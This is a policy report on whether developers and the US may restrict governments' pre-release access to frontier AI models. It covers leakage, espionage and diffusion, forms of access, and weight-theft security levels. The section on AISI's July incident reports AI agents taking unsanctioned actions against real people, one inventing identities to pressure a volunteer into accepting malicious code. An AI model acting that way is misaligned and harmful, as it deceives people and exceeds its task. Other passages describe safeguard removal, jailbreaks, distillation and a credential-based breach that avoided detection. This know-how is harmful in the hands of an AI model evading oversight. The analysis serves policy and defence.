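# Security and nonproliferation arguments for restricting government access to unreleased frontier AI models

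## The security case for limiting which governments see unreleased models

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and some let a government examine a new model before release. Most governments get no such access. When a developer or the United States government refuses one of them, the usual justification is security. The other government might let the model leak, have spies in its own offices, or acquire a dangerous capability for itself. This argument most affects the Global South (the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, a political grouping whose membership is disputed), whose governments are so far not part of the testing arrangements that developers have announced.

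### Models, weights and tests

The British government defines frontier models as "highly capable general purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A model that meets this definition this year may therefore no longer qualify next year.

An AI developer mainly guards a file containing the model's weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and lets customers send questions to the model on its computers (query access). If the developer instead publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and the developer cannot take it back.

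Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or faults before its general release, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help an amateur make a chemical weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for legitimate chemistry or to poison people. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time and mostly kept answering even when they had recognised that a question had a harmful use.

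A developer's filters and refusals make testing harder because they hide what the underlying model can do. Developers therefore "frequently" give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute. A government tester may thus have access to a more dangerous model than the public will ever get, and much of the worry about testers stems from that access.

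### Who tests, and who does not

Until late 2023, companies only briefed officials about the risks of their models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain that November committed to independent testing, and the idea of a public "AI safety institute" came out of the same meeting.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards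 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, had no permanent head, and no longer published its research.

Less is documented beyond these two. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) mentions arrangements between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the safety institutes of the US, the UK and Japan, and compares them with a new agreement with Australia. In that agreement, Anthropic promised to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, which may not include evaluations before release. Australia's institute was "currently being established" in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety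 and security* (2026).

The question of access became urgent with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. About 50 partners took part at first, and Anthropic added some 150 more, from over 15 countries, in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

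Glasswing is a company's programme for cyber defenders, and people often confuse it with government testing. A bank in Glasswing uses the model to look for holes in the bank's own software, while a government institute tests the model itself for dangers. A country can have many Glasswing members and no government testing, so the members' nationality is little guide to which states can judge a model for themselves. In May 2026, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) described the British institute as the only non-American entity with access to Mythos.

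Even Britain's access proved insecure. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, a successor model launched on 1 September 2026, to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time it had not submitted one of its models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing *Politico*. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him cautioning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of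 any outcome".

As far as public reporting shows, no government of the Global South tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. India has come closest. The first Glasswing group contained no Indian company, and the industry body Nasscom wrote to Anthropic to ask for places, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. By late May, Business Today (2026) was reporting that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two large Indian software firms, would probably get Mythos Preview to check their own systems, a defensive use like Glasswing's. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that by July, with US restrictions impeding access to the newer Mythos 5, India's IT ministry had begun to stress-test critical code with other frontier models instead. This testing can help India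 find holes in its software, but it doesn't show the ministry what Mythos 5 can do.

### Leakage

The case for limiting which governments see unreleased models contains three separate arguments, which need different evidence and have different remedies. The first is about leakage. Every organisation with access to an unreleased model has staff, contractors and passwords that a thief could exploit, and the thief only has to get past the weakest organisation. The argument assumes that a new recipient opens a new route to the model, that whatever leaks is dangerous in the hands of whoever ends up with it, and that the leak can't be undone. The last assumption is clearly true of stolen weights, which a thief can copy without limit. It is much less true of a stolen login, which the developer can cancel once it notices the theft.

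Mythos Preview provides some evidence that limiting access to a small group can fail. In April 2026, within weeks of the launch, Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) noted reports that unauthorised users may have briefly reached the model through private online forums. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier accidentally exposed its own draft announcement of the model. Neither report involves a foreign government or stolen weights, and the second concerns a document, not a model. The reports support the general premise that restricted material leaks, but they also show that the risk was well above zero before any further government asked for access, which makes it harder to attribute that risk to the next applicant.

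Officials have seldom spelled this argument out. The Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit reports that the Trump administration told developers to withhold models until US authorities "deemed them secure", but that may refer to how the models behave rather than the risk of theft. Anthropic's practice supports the argument more clearly, since each of the 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The company evidently considers careless recipients a hazard, but it responded by setting requirements that organisations in more than 15 countries were eligible to meet.

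### Espionage

A government with excellent security can still be the wrong recipient if a hostile intelligence service has an agent on the agency's staff or receives material from the agency by agreement. The espionage argument therefore applies only if a hostile service has a real channel into the body that would do the testing (a channel into some other ministry is weaker evidence) and the access would give that service something it lacks and could not get more easily elsewhere.

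A leak of a tester's notes could be harmful even if the model's weights never left the developer's computers. The notes might include the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, the tasks at which it surprised the testers, and perhaps a list of unpatched flaws it found in common software. They would also be easy to leak, since they fit in an email.

The closest thing to an official statement of the argument is a letter dated 12 June 2026 from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the letter required Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It cited the technology's importance to US national security and a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The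 Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Mondaq. Although the letter reflected a fear of adversaries, it restricted access by nationality, so it applied to British government evaluators as well as hostile spies.

The strongest version of the espionage argument would name the government, the agency and the hostile service, and explain how the service gets material from the agency. Such evidence is nearly always secret. The refusing state cannot publish it without exposing its source, and the refused government cannot answer an accusation it has not heard. Outsiders can still make a rough check by asking whether the refusing state shares other secrets of similar sensitivity with the same agency. If it does, either it does not consider the risk of a leak serious or it needs to explain why the model is an exception.

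### Diffusion

Even if nothing leaks and nobody spies, a government that tests an unreleased model, or its army, police or contractors, may gain a new ability to do harm. This is the diffusion argument, and it is the closest to nonproliferation, the policy of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to further states or groups. Its premises are that the model has a hazardous ability the government lacks, that the government keeps some of that ability after testing ends, that it or its agents would misuse the ability or pass it on, and that they would not have obtained it anyway at about the same time.

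A government that is only allowed to question a model can still acquire some of its abilities. One way is distillation, in which the government collects a great many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. Cyber testing is more direct, because a test of whether a model can find flaws in software turns up actual flaws. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in its first weeks, and by June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. A government that tested the model on the software that runs a neighbour's power grid would gain usable means of attack from a session that looked legitimate.

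Anthropic has made the general form of this argument more openly than any government. In a draft announcement quoted by Fortune, it warned of coming models that exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders can respond. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* cites the company's fear that such capabilities will soon spread "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". But Anthropic was arguing for holding the model back from the general public and giving defenders a head start. In the same launch text, it counted "governments across the world" among those with essential roles in the defence. Its argument supports restricting a particular foreign government only if that government is likely to carry out attacks or carelessly give an attacker access. That is easy to show for a state with a record of cyberattacks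 on its neighbours, but harder for a health ministry's technical unit in a small country.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, refusing governments access to such models in order to prevent diffusion would only delay it until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027.

### What would justify a refusal

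All three arguments can be sound in general and still fail to justify turning away, say, Kenya or Brazil. To support a refusal, the argument must meet four conditions, each judged for the particular government and for the access that it requested:

1. The government adds the risk. What counts is the danger that this recipient creates beyond the danger already present from the developer, its partners and the governments that have access.
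2. The added risk is serious, taking together how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
3. No workable condition on the access would remove the risk or bring it down to a level that the refuser accepts from others.
4. The remaining risk is greater than the cost of refusal, including the cost to the country refused.

The first condition matters more than it seems to. Some 200 organisations had joined or were joining Glasswing by June 2026, so a developer that worries about one more recipient is considering an addition to a large group. The condition also exposes a weakness in rules that go by category, such as foreign nationality in the Lutnick letter or a country's tier in a US export rule of January 2025. The risk of leakage depends on how well an agency guards its systems, the risk of espionage on who has penetrated them, and the risk of diffusion on what the agency would do with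 the ability. None of these arguments rests on region or national income. Both may go along with weak computer security in some places, but then the weak security is the reason to refuse access, and whoever refuses can inspect it.

The security risk depends heavily on what kind of access the government requests. Letting an agency hold a model's weights might be unacceptable even if letting it use the model on the developer's computers would be tolerable, so the form of access has to be settled before anyone can estimate the risk. If supervised queries would answer the government's questions, the developer can reasonably refuse to hand over a copy, but it needs a further reason to refuse all access.

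There is a reasonable case for making foreign governments wait to see a new model. Until someone has measured what the model can do, nobody can say which conditions would make it safe to share, and the developer's home government is a natural choice to examine it first. This seems the most charitable reading of the White House's request in September, which by Kelly's account was for a US review before the models went to international partners. The argument does not justify excluding a government once the review is over. The senior US official whom *Politico* quoted gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", but this is about ownership and doesn't address any of the four conditions.

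Of the conditions for refusing access, weighing the harm of refusal is the one a refuser is most likely to skip, since others bear most of that harm. In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, Tuhu Nugraha argues that countries outside the testing circle must prepare for new dangers with less information, less time and often weaker institutions. The article does not quantify the harm, but India's situation in April 2026 gives some idea of it. According to Elets CIO, the national cyber-response team and the financial sector had reportedly been told to speed up their defences against what models like Mythos could do, while the government was still asking to see Mythos.

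A cautious official might object that these conditions demand proof that can't be obtained, and that any real doubt should count against access because good spies go undetected and stolen weights can't be recovered. This objection is strong when a government wants its own copy of the weights. It is weaker when the developer can log every query and cut the connection, because most of what could go wrong then stops when access ends, although testers would keep their notes. The companies and agencies that already have access can't prove that they harbour no spies either, so a precaution applied only to newcomers still has to be justified by some fact about the newcomer.

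The four conditions apply only when a developer gives security as its reason for refusing access to a government. Even AISI's access rests on voluntary agreements, and a developer may refuse without meeting the conditions if its staff are busy or it sees no commercial benefit.

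## Forms of access and the conditions that make each safer

The first step in judging a refusal is to itemise what the government asked for, which could be anything from a summary of test results to a copy of the weights. Specialists usually speak of black-box access (the tester sees only questions and answers), grey-box access (some internal information as well) and white-box access (everything inside the model), but they draw the lines in different places, so two parties could agree on "black-box access" and have very different models in mind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts such a version in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and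 source code.

It is more useful to sort requests by what leaves the developer's control:

| Form of access | What leaves the developer's control | Worst plausible misuse | Security arguments that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing or test report | A document | A hostile service learns which attacks on the safeguards worked | Leakage and espionage, in proportion to the detail |
| Queries, safeguards on | Answers of the kind the public version would give | Early use of the model; distillation | All three, weakly |
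| Queries, safeguards off | Answers to any request, including attack code | The tester, or a thief with the tester's login, attacks real systems | Diffusion above all; leakage of logins; espionage against test notes |
| Deeper access | Internal data, reasoning traces, details of the safeguards | A guide to defeating the released model's safeguards; partial reconstruction of the model | All three, with espionage more serious than for queries |
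| Custody | The weights | Theft of the file; unlimited use that nobody monitors | All three, at full strength |

### Briefings and safeguarded queries

Briefings vary widely in how much they disclose. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which Charnock and colleagues cite as an example of minimal disclosure. At the other extreme, a developer hands over full reports and transcripts, which may include details of specific pathogens or weak points in the safeguards and would be far more useful to a spy. Since the developer can cut the hazardous passages, it would be hard to justify refusing an edited report on security grounds. But the government can't check what it reads, and it depends on the questions other people thought to ask, so a ministry worried about fraud in Bengali may receive a report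 that covers only chemistry questions in English.

Query access lets the government put its own questions to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, partly because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. If the developer is about to release the model anyway, safeguarded queries give the government only a few weeks' head start on other customers. The government's advantage would not be so limited with a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, because most people would not get access.

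Testers who query a model with its safeguards on can't tell whether a missing answer reflects inability or refusal. Those limited to the commercial version may also reach usage caps before they collect enough answers for a reliable statistic.

### Queries with the safeguards off

A government can learn a great deal about dangerous abilities without seeing inside a model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports success rates on set tasks. Some were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model did this in three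 out of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, so AISI could not tell whether the model could also take over a well-defended network.

The abilities that make these tests informative also make the access hazardous. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A tester could obtain a working attack from a session with the safeguards off, and would still have it after their login was cancelled.

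A tester can also do harm by accident, which none of the three security arguments covers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July that used AI agents (models that use software tools to act over many steps). The institute gave the agents open internet access and turned the developers' cyber filters off, as was standard in its cyber testing. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

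The agents were working on the task AISI had set them and acted from AISI's own machines. Nobody had stolen or leaked anything. An alert about unusual outgoing traffic exposed the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began, and AISI shut the runs down within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the incident is a reason to demand better controls from every tester, including AISI. A developer may also fairly ask whether a less experienced agency would notice as soon.

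### Deeper access and custody

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why a tester might want more than a model's answers. A query can prove that a model has a fault by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can prove that the fault is absent, and evidence from inside the model can come closer to doing so. The paper gives the example of a model that may flatter users by echoing their politics. With queries alone, a tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, lets the tester check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers.

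Testers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) to learn what a thief or a careless customer could get it to do, since a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before answering, help show whether a poor score reflects a real limit on its abilities.

This deeper access exposes more of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. They also cite research suggesting that a tester with enough internal data might recover some of the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of internal data may allow someone to reconstruct the model, and they consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

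A thief who breaks into a government's computers can take the weights only if the government has custody of them. With every other form of access, the thief gets notes, answers or a login. An intruder might try to use the tester's connection to reach the developer's servers, but that would be theft from the developer, made possible by a failure of the developer's own security.

Custody of the weights adds little to what a government can test. Casper and colleagues compare full white-box access with "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester runs any process on the model through the developer's servers. Every test in their comparison that is possible with full access is also possible with de facto access, and the only difference is that a tester with full access can copy the weights. Custody does give a government privacy, because the developer can't see its questions, and permanence,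 because the developer can't cut it off. A government may have respectable reasons for wanting both, but these same features make custody dangerous.

In an intermediate arrangement, the developer runs the model in a data centre in the other country but keeps control of the machines. In its security policy for the OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises protections built into the hardware and continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models. Hosting the model there puts the weights within the host state's physical reach, but the host learns no more about the model than it would from a remote session.

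### What the American and British institutes receive

Both institutes get much more than ordinary queries. The fullest lists come from the developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the British institute:

- prototypes of its safeguards that it had not made public
- versions of its models with some protections removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
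- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor for misuse

OpenAI also switched off selected defences on request and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. They received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, live scores from the filters that detect dangerous conversations, details of how the safeguards fit together, and a record of known vulnerabilities. One attack they developed led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards rather than patch that one vulnerability.

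CAISI got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. It later found an attack on the released product that took over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In 2026 OpenAI also gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its cyber abilities and safeguards.

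Companies have an interest in presenting government testing of their safeguards as a success, but the flaws they admit to are specific, and AISI has confirmed that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The record of known vulnerabilities is probably what a spy would value most. Anthropic has therefore already accepted a serious espionage risk with two governments, presumably because it trusts them to protect secrets and wants the flaws found.

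None of these accounts mentions a copy of the weights. In the US, NIST's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may be an exception, because they support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part. A network sealed off from the internet can't reach a developer's ordinary servers, so such a test would probably need a copy of the model inside the secure area. NIST's notice doesn't specify how that works or who controls the machines.

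The terms of access vary from one model to the next. RUSI describes the standards for access as fragmented, ad hoc and set by developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A government asking for the same access as Britain would need to specify the model and the year.

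### What the safer arrangements cost the tester

Casper and colleagues proposed that auditors use interfaces on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. This gives the tester less privacy, because the developer can log every question. Logging is good for security, but it also lets the developer adjust the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. When the developer is a foreign company, the questions also show it what the government is worried about.

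A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, it could hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves currently require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

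Testing at the developer's premises allows the closest examination with little chance that the weights will leave the site, and nuclear inspectors already work this way. It suits large institutes better than small ones, because an agency with six specialists can't easily spare three of them for a month. Visitors work without their colleagues and some of their tools, and may have to work under escort without wireless connections. The visit may also be legally impossible, since the Lutnick letter of June 2026 barred foreign nationals inside the United States as well as outside it.

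Vetting and confidentiality contracts look cheaper. Casper and colleagues argue, from the example of financial auditing, that legal duties could make an auditor about as safe as one of the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That argument is weaker for governments, because a company can sue an accounting firm but has little recourse against a state that orders its own official to hand over the notes. Technical limits, such as accounts that expire and permissions that cover only the task, therefore matter more for governments. Vetting is also harder on small countries than on large ones, because it may disqualify several of the few people able to do the work, and it gives the names of those people to a foreign company or government.

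Of these conditions, query limits make test results the least reliable. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit, so a tester with a smaller allowance would have underestimated the model. Limiting the number of attempts can also mislead. If the model's true success rate on "The Last Ones" is three in ten, a tester allowed only three attempts would see no success about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34) and might report that the model can't take over the network. Query limits make distillation harder, but they offer little protection against the discovery of a software flaw, because one good answer may be enough. A developer worried about cyber misuse is therefore safer allowing many queries and monitoring them than allowing a few without monitoring.

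After its July incident, AISI said it would require its evaluators to justify internet access for cyber tests and would introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. A new tester could adopt both measures from the start. Neither makes the test much less informative if the agents have the tools they need, but somebody has to build the controls and be on duty to respond.

A joint test with an established institute avoids most of these expenses. In 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and their agreement of that year also covers sharing access to models, according to AISI. The newcomer could supply the questions, its knowledge of local systems and perhaps an observer, while the institute ran the model under controls the developer had already accepted. Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear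 Security Administration divided the work similarly, with the government contributing expertise on nuclear weapons and the company doing the technical work. A joint test adds almost no new routes to the model. But the newcomer has to reveal its concerns to another state and depend on an institute that can lose its own access, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1.

### A cyber agency with two questions

Suppose a national cyber agency asks a developer for "access" to an unreleased model. The agency fears that criminals will use the model to break into the country's payment system, and it suspects that the safeguards work less well in the country's main language, say Amharic, than in English. Investigating these two concerns calls for different forms of access.

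To answer the language question, the agency needs the safeguards on, since it is testing them. Its staff could write 300 harmful requests in Amharic, with the same requests in English for comparison, and send them through a session on the developer's computers. If the model refuses every request in Amharic, and the requests are a fair sample, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred requests of that kind would get through (the usual approximation is three divided by the number of trials). It can't conclude that a determined attacker would fail, because such tests often miss jailbreaks. If some requests get through, the agency can compare the English results to see whether the language is the cause. It should send the requests that got through to the developer and keep them out of its report until there is a fix.

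For the payment system, the agency should look first at existing reports. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. That doesn't show how a model would do against a system with active defenders, so the agency needs to run its own test. The safeguards should be off, because criminals may find a jailbreak or use a rival model with no filters. The agency doesn't need to see activations or fine-tune the model to find out whether it can get in. Custody of the model would keep the results private but wouldn't make the test more informative.

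The test can run on a replica with invented accounts, defended by the agency's own staff. The agency blocks all outgoing traffic except the connection to the model and tells the agents specifically what is out of bounds, which AISI's instructions had not done. The developer hosts the model, gives named staff access that expires, and keeps logs. Either side can stop a run. Ten attempts, each with AISI's token allowance, would be a reasonable minimum. The agreement should restrict the targets to the replica and require the agency to report any flaw in commercial software to its maker, since banks in other countries may use the same product.

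The developer, a foreign company, could still learn from the logs how the agency's payment system works and where it breaks. The agency can leave out components that don't affect the result, negotiate a date for deleting the logs and repair the flaws quickly, but without an enclave it can't completely hide the flaws from the developer.

The developer might still worry that the agency would use what it learned against a neighbour. Links to an intelligence service can't justify that worry on their own, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI shares work on cyber defence, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Evidence that this agency had attacked other countries' systems would be a good reason to deny it a safeguards-off session. The developer could then still allow the Amharic test and have its own staff run the payment test on the agency's replica, though the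 agency would have to trust the company's report of the results.

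## How much more likely a leak becomes when more governments have access

The added risk of a leak from one more government depends on what that government holds and on how well the developer and its existing partners protect the same material.

### Routes out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff or seizing the data centre by force. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

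A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so the developer can hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers and watching for unusual transfers. These precautions protect only the copies on those servers, and RAND warns that a less secure copy elsewhere can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A government that held its own copy would create this weakness unless it guarded the weights as well as the developer does.

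Stealing an account is much easier, since the thief needs only a password or an API key (a code that lets a program use the model). The thief may get it from a contractor the developer has never vetted. Insiders who abuse their legitimate access don't need to break in. RAND's experts disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's document, gives Anthropic's two criteria for a successful distillation attack. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and the copy must get measurably better at high-risk work such as coding, cyber-offence or biology. The Amharic test described earlier would produce 600 transcripts. A broad evaluation lasting several months could pass 10,000, so volume alone won't distinguish an honest tester from a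 copier.

Anthropic defends against distillation mainly by hiding the model's reasoning, because training on it would make a copy better. Customers see a summary of the reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what Fable 5 writes between uses of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced how much a copy improved at coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. A tester who receives full reasoning traces gets the material the defences are meant to hide, so a developer can fairly ask why a government needs them and limit how many it gets.

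Test results are harder to contain because people can remember them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem, protecting the techniques behind AI models. These techniques leak through casual conversations, conference talks and screens that other people can see. Experts consulted for the study rated obtaining them through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. As its main remedy, the study proposes giving each person only the part of the secret they need. This is hard to do in a testing team of six, though six people are easier to vet and supervise than a large staff.

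### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
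| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on data leaving the system; four independent layers of security |
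| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It understood that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

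Those considering a refusal can ask which security level an agency meets, which is more precise than asking whether its country is "secure". A developer at SL2 can't cite weak security as its reason for refusing custody to an agency at SL3. A small agency would struggle even with SL2, which requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. A six-person unit can't manage that alone, although its parent ministry or the national cyber agency might provide the staff.

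RAND adds that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. This matters for any plan to host a model abroad, but the added difficulty depends on how the particular country's service behaves.

### What developers could resist in 2025 and 2026

Developers don't generally publish a RAND level for themselves. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much lower (Thiergart, 2025). She co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible for American developers, so she is well placed to judge, but she presented this as her own estimate.

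*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, found that security varied among AI developers and might not stop sophisticated attackers. Some had made no public commitments on security.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that devise a new chain of attack for the theft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still considered such states out of scope, along with sophisticated insiders, and said that no frontier developer met the higher standard of protecting against them. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that this was no longer good enough for a company with an unreleased model more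 capable than Mythos 5.

The highest security level remains a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of a standard for that level. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

If the most capable states can already steal the weights from the developer, giving a copy to a testing unit in Ghana would add little to their chances. It would add more to the chances of a crime syndicate or a middling intelligence service that couldn't get past the developer's defences but might get past the unit's. Most of the added risk from custody therefore comes from attackers in the middle of RAND's scale, and a recipient's security has to match the developer's against them.

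Refusing governments access may also give them a motive to steal the model. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become comparatively more attractive as developers close the easier ways of extracting a model's abilities. The same reasoning applies to any government that has a capable intelligence service and no other way to examine the model, although Anthropic was not writing about governments that had been refused access.

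### The Mythos Preview breach

In the best-documented leak of access to a restricted model, a handful of people got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model and Project Glasswing. This account comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source.

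The people who gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model belonged to a private online forum that collects information about unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of them worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. Details from an earlier data breach at another company helped the group find Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the breach to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of its vendor.

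The group was still using the model two weeks later and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly avoided offensive cyber tasks to escape detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the intrusion had gone beyond that environment.

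The company's August Risk Report probably describes the same breach, since the month, the contractors and the two-week duration all match, although the published summaries don't connect the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

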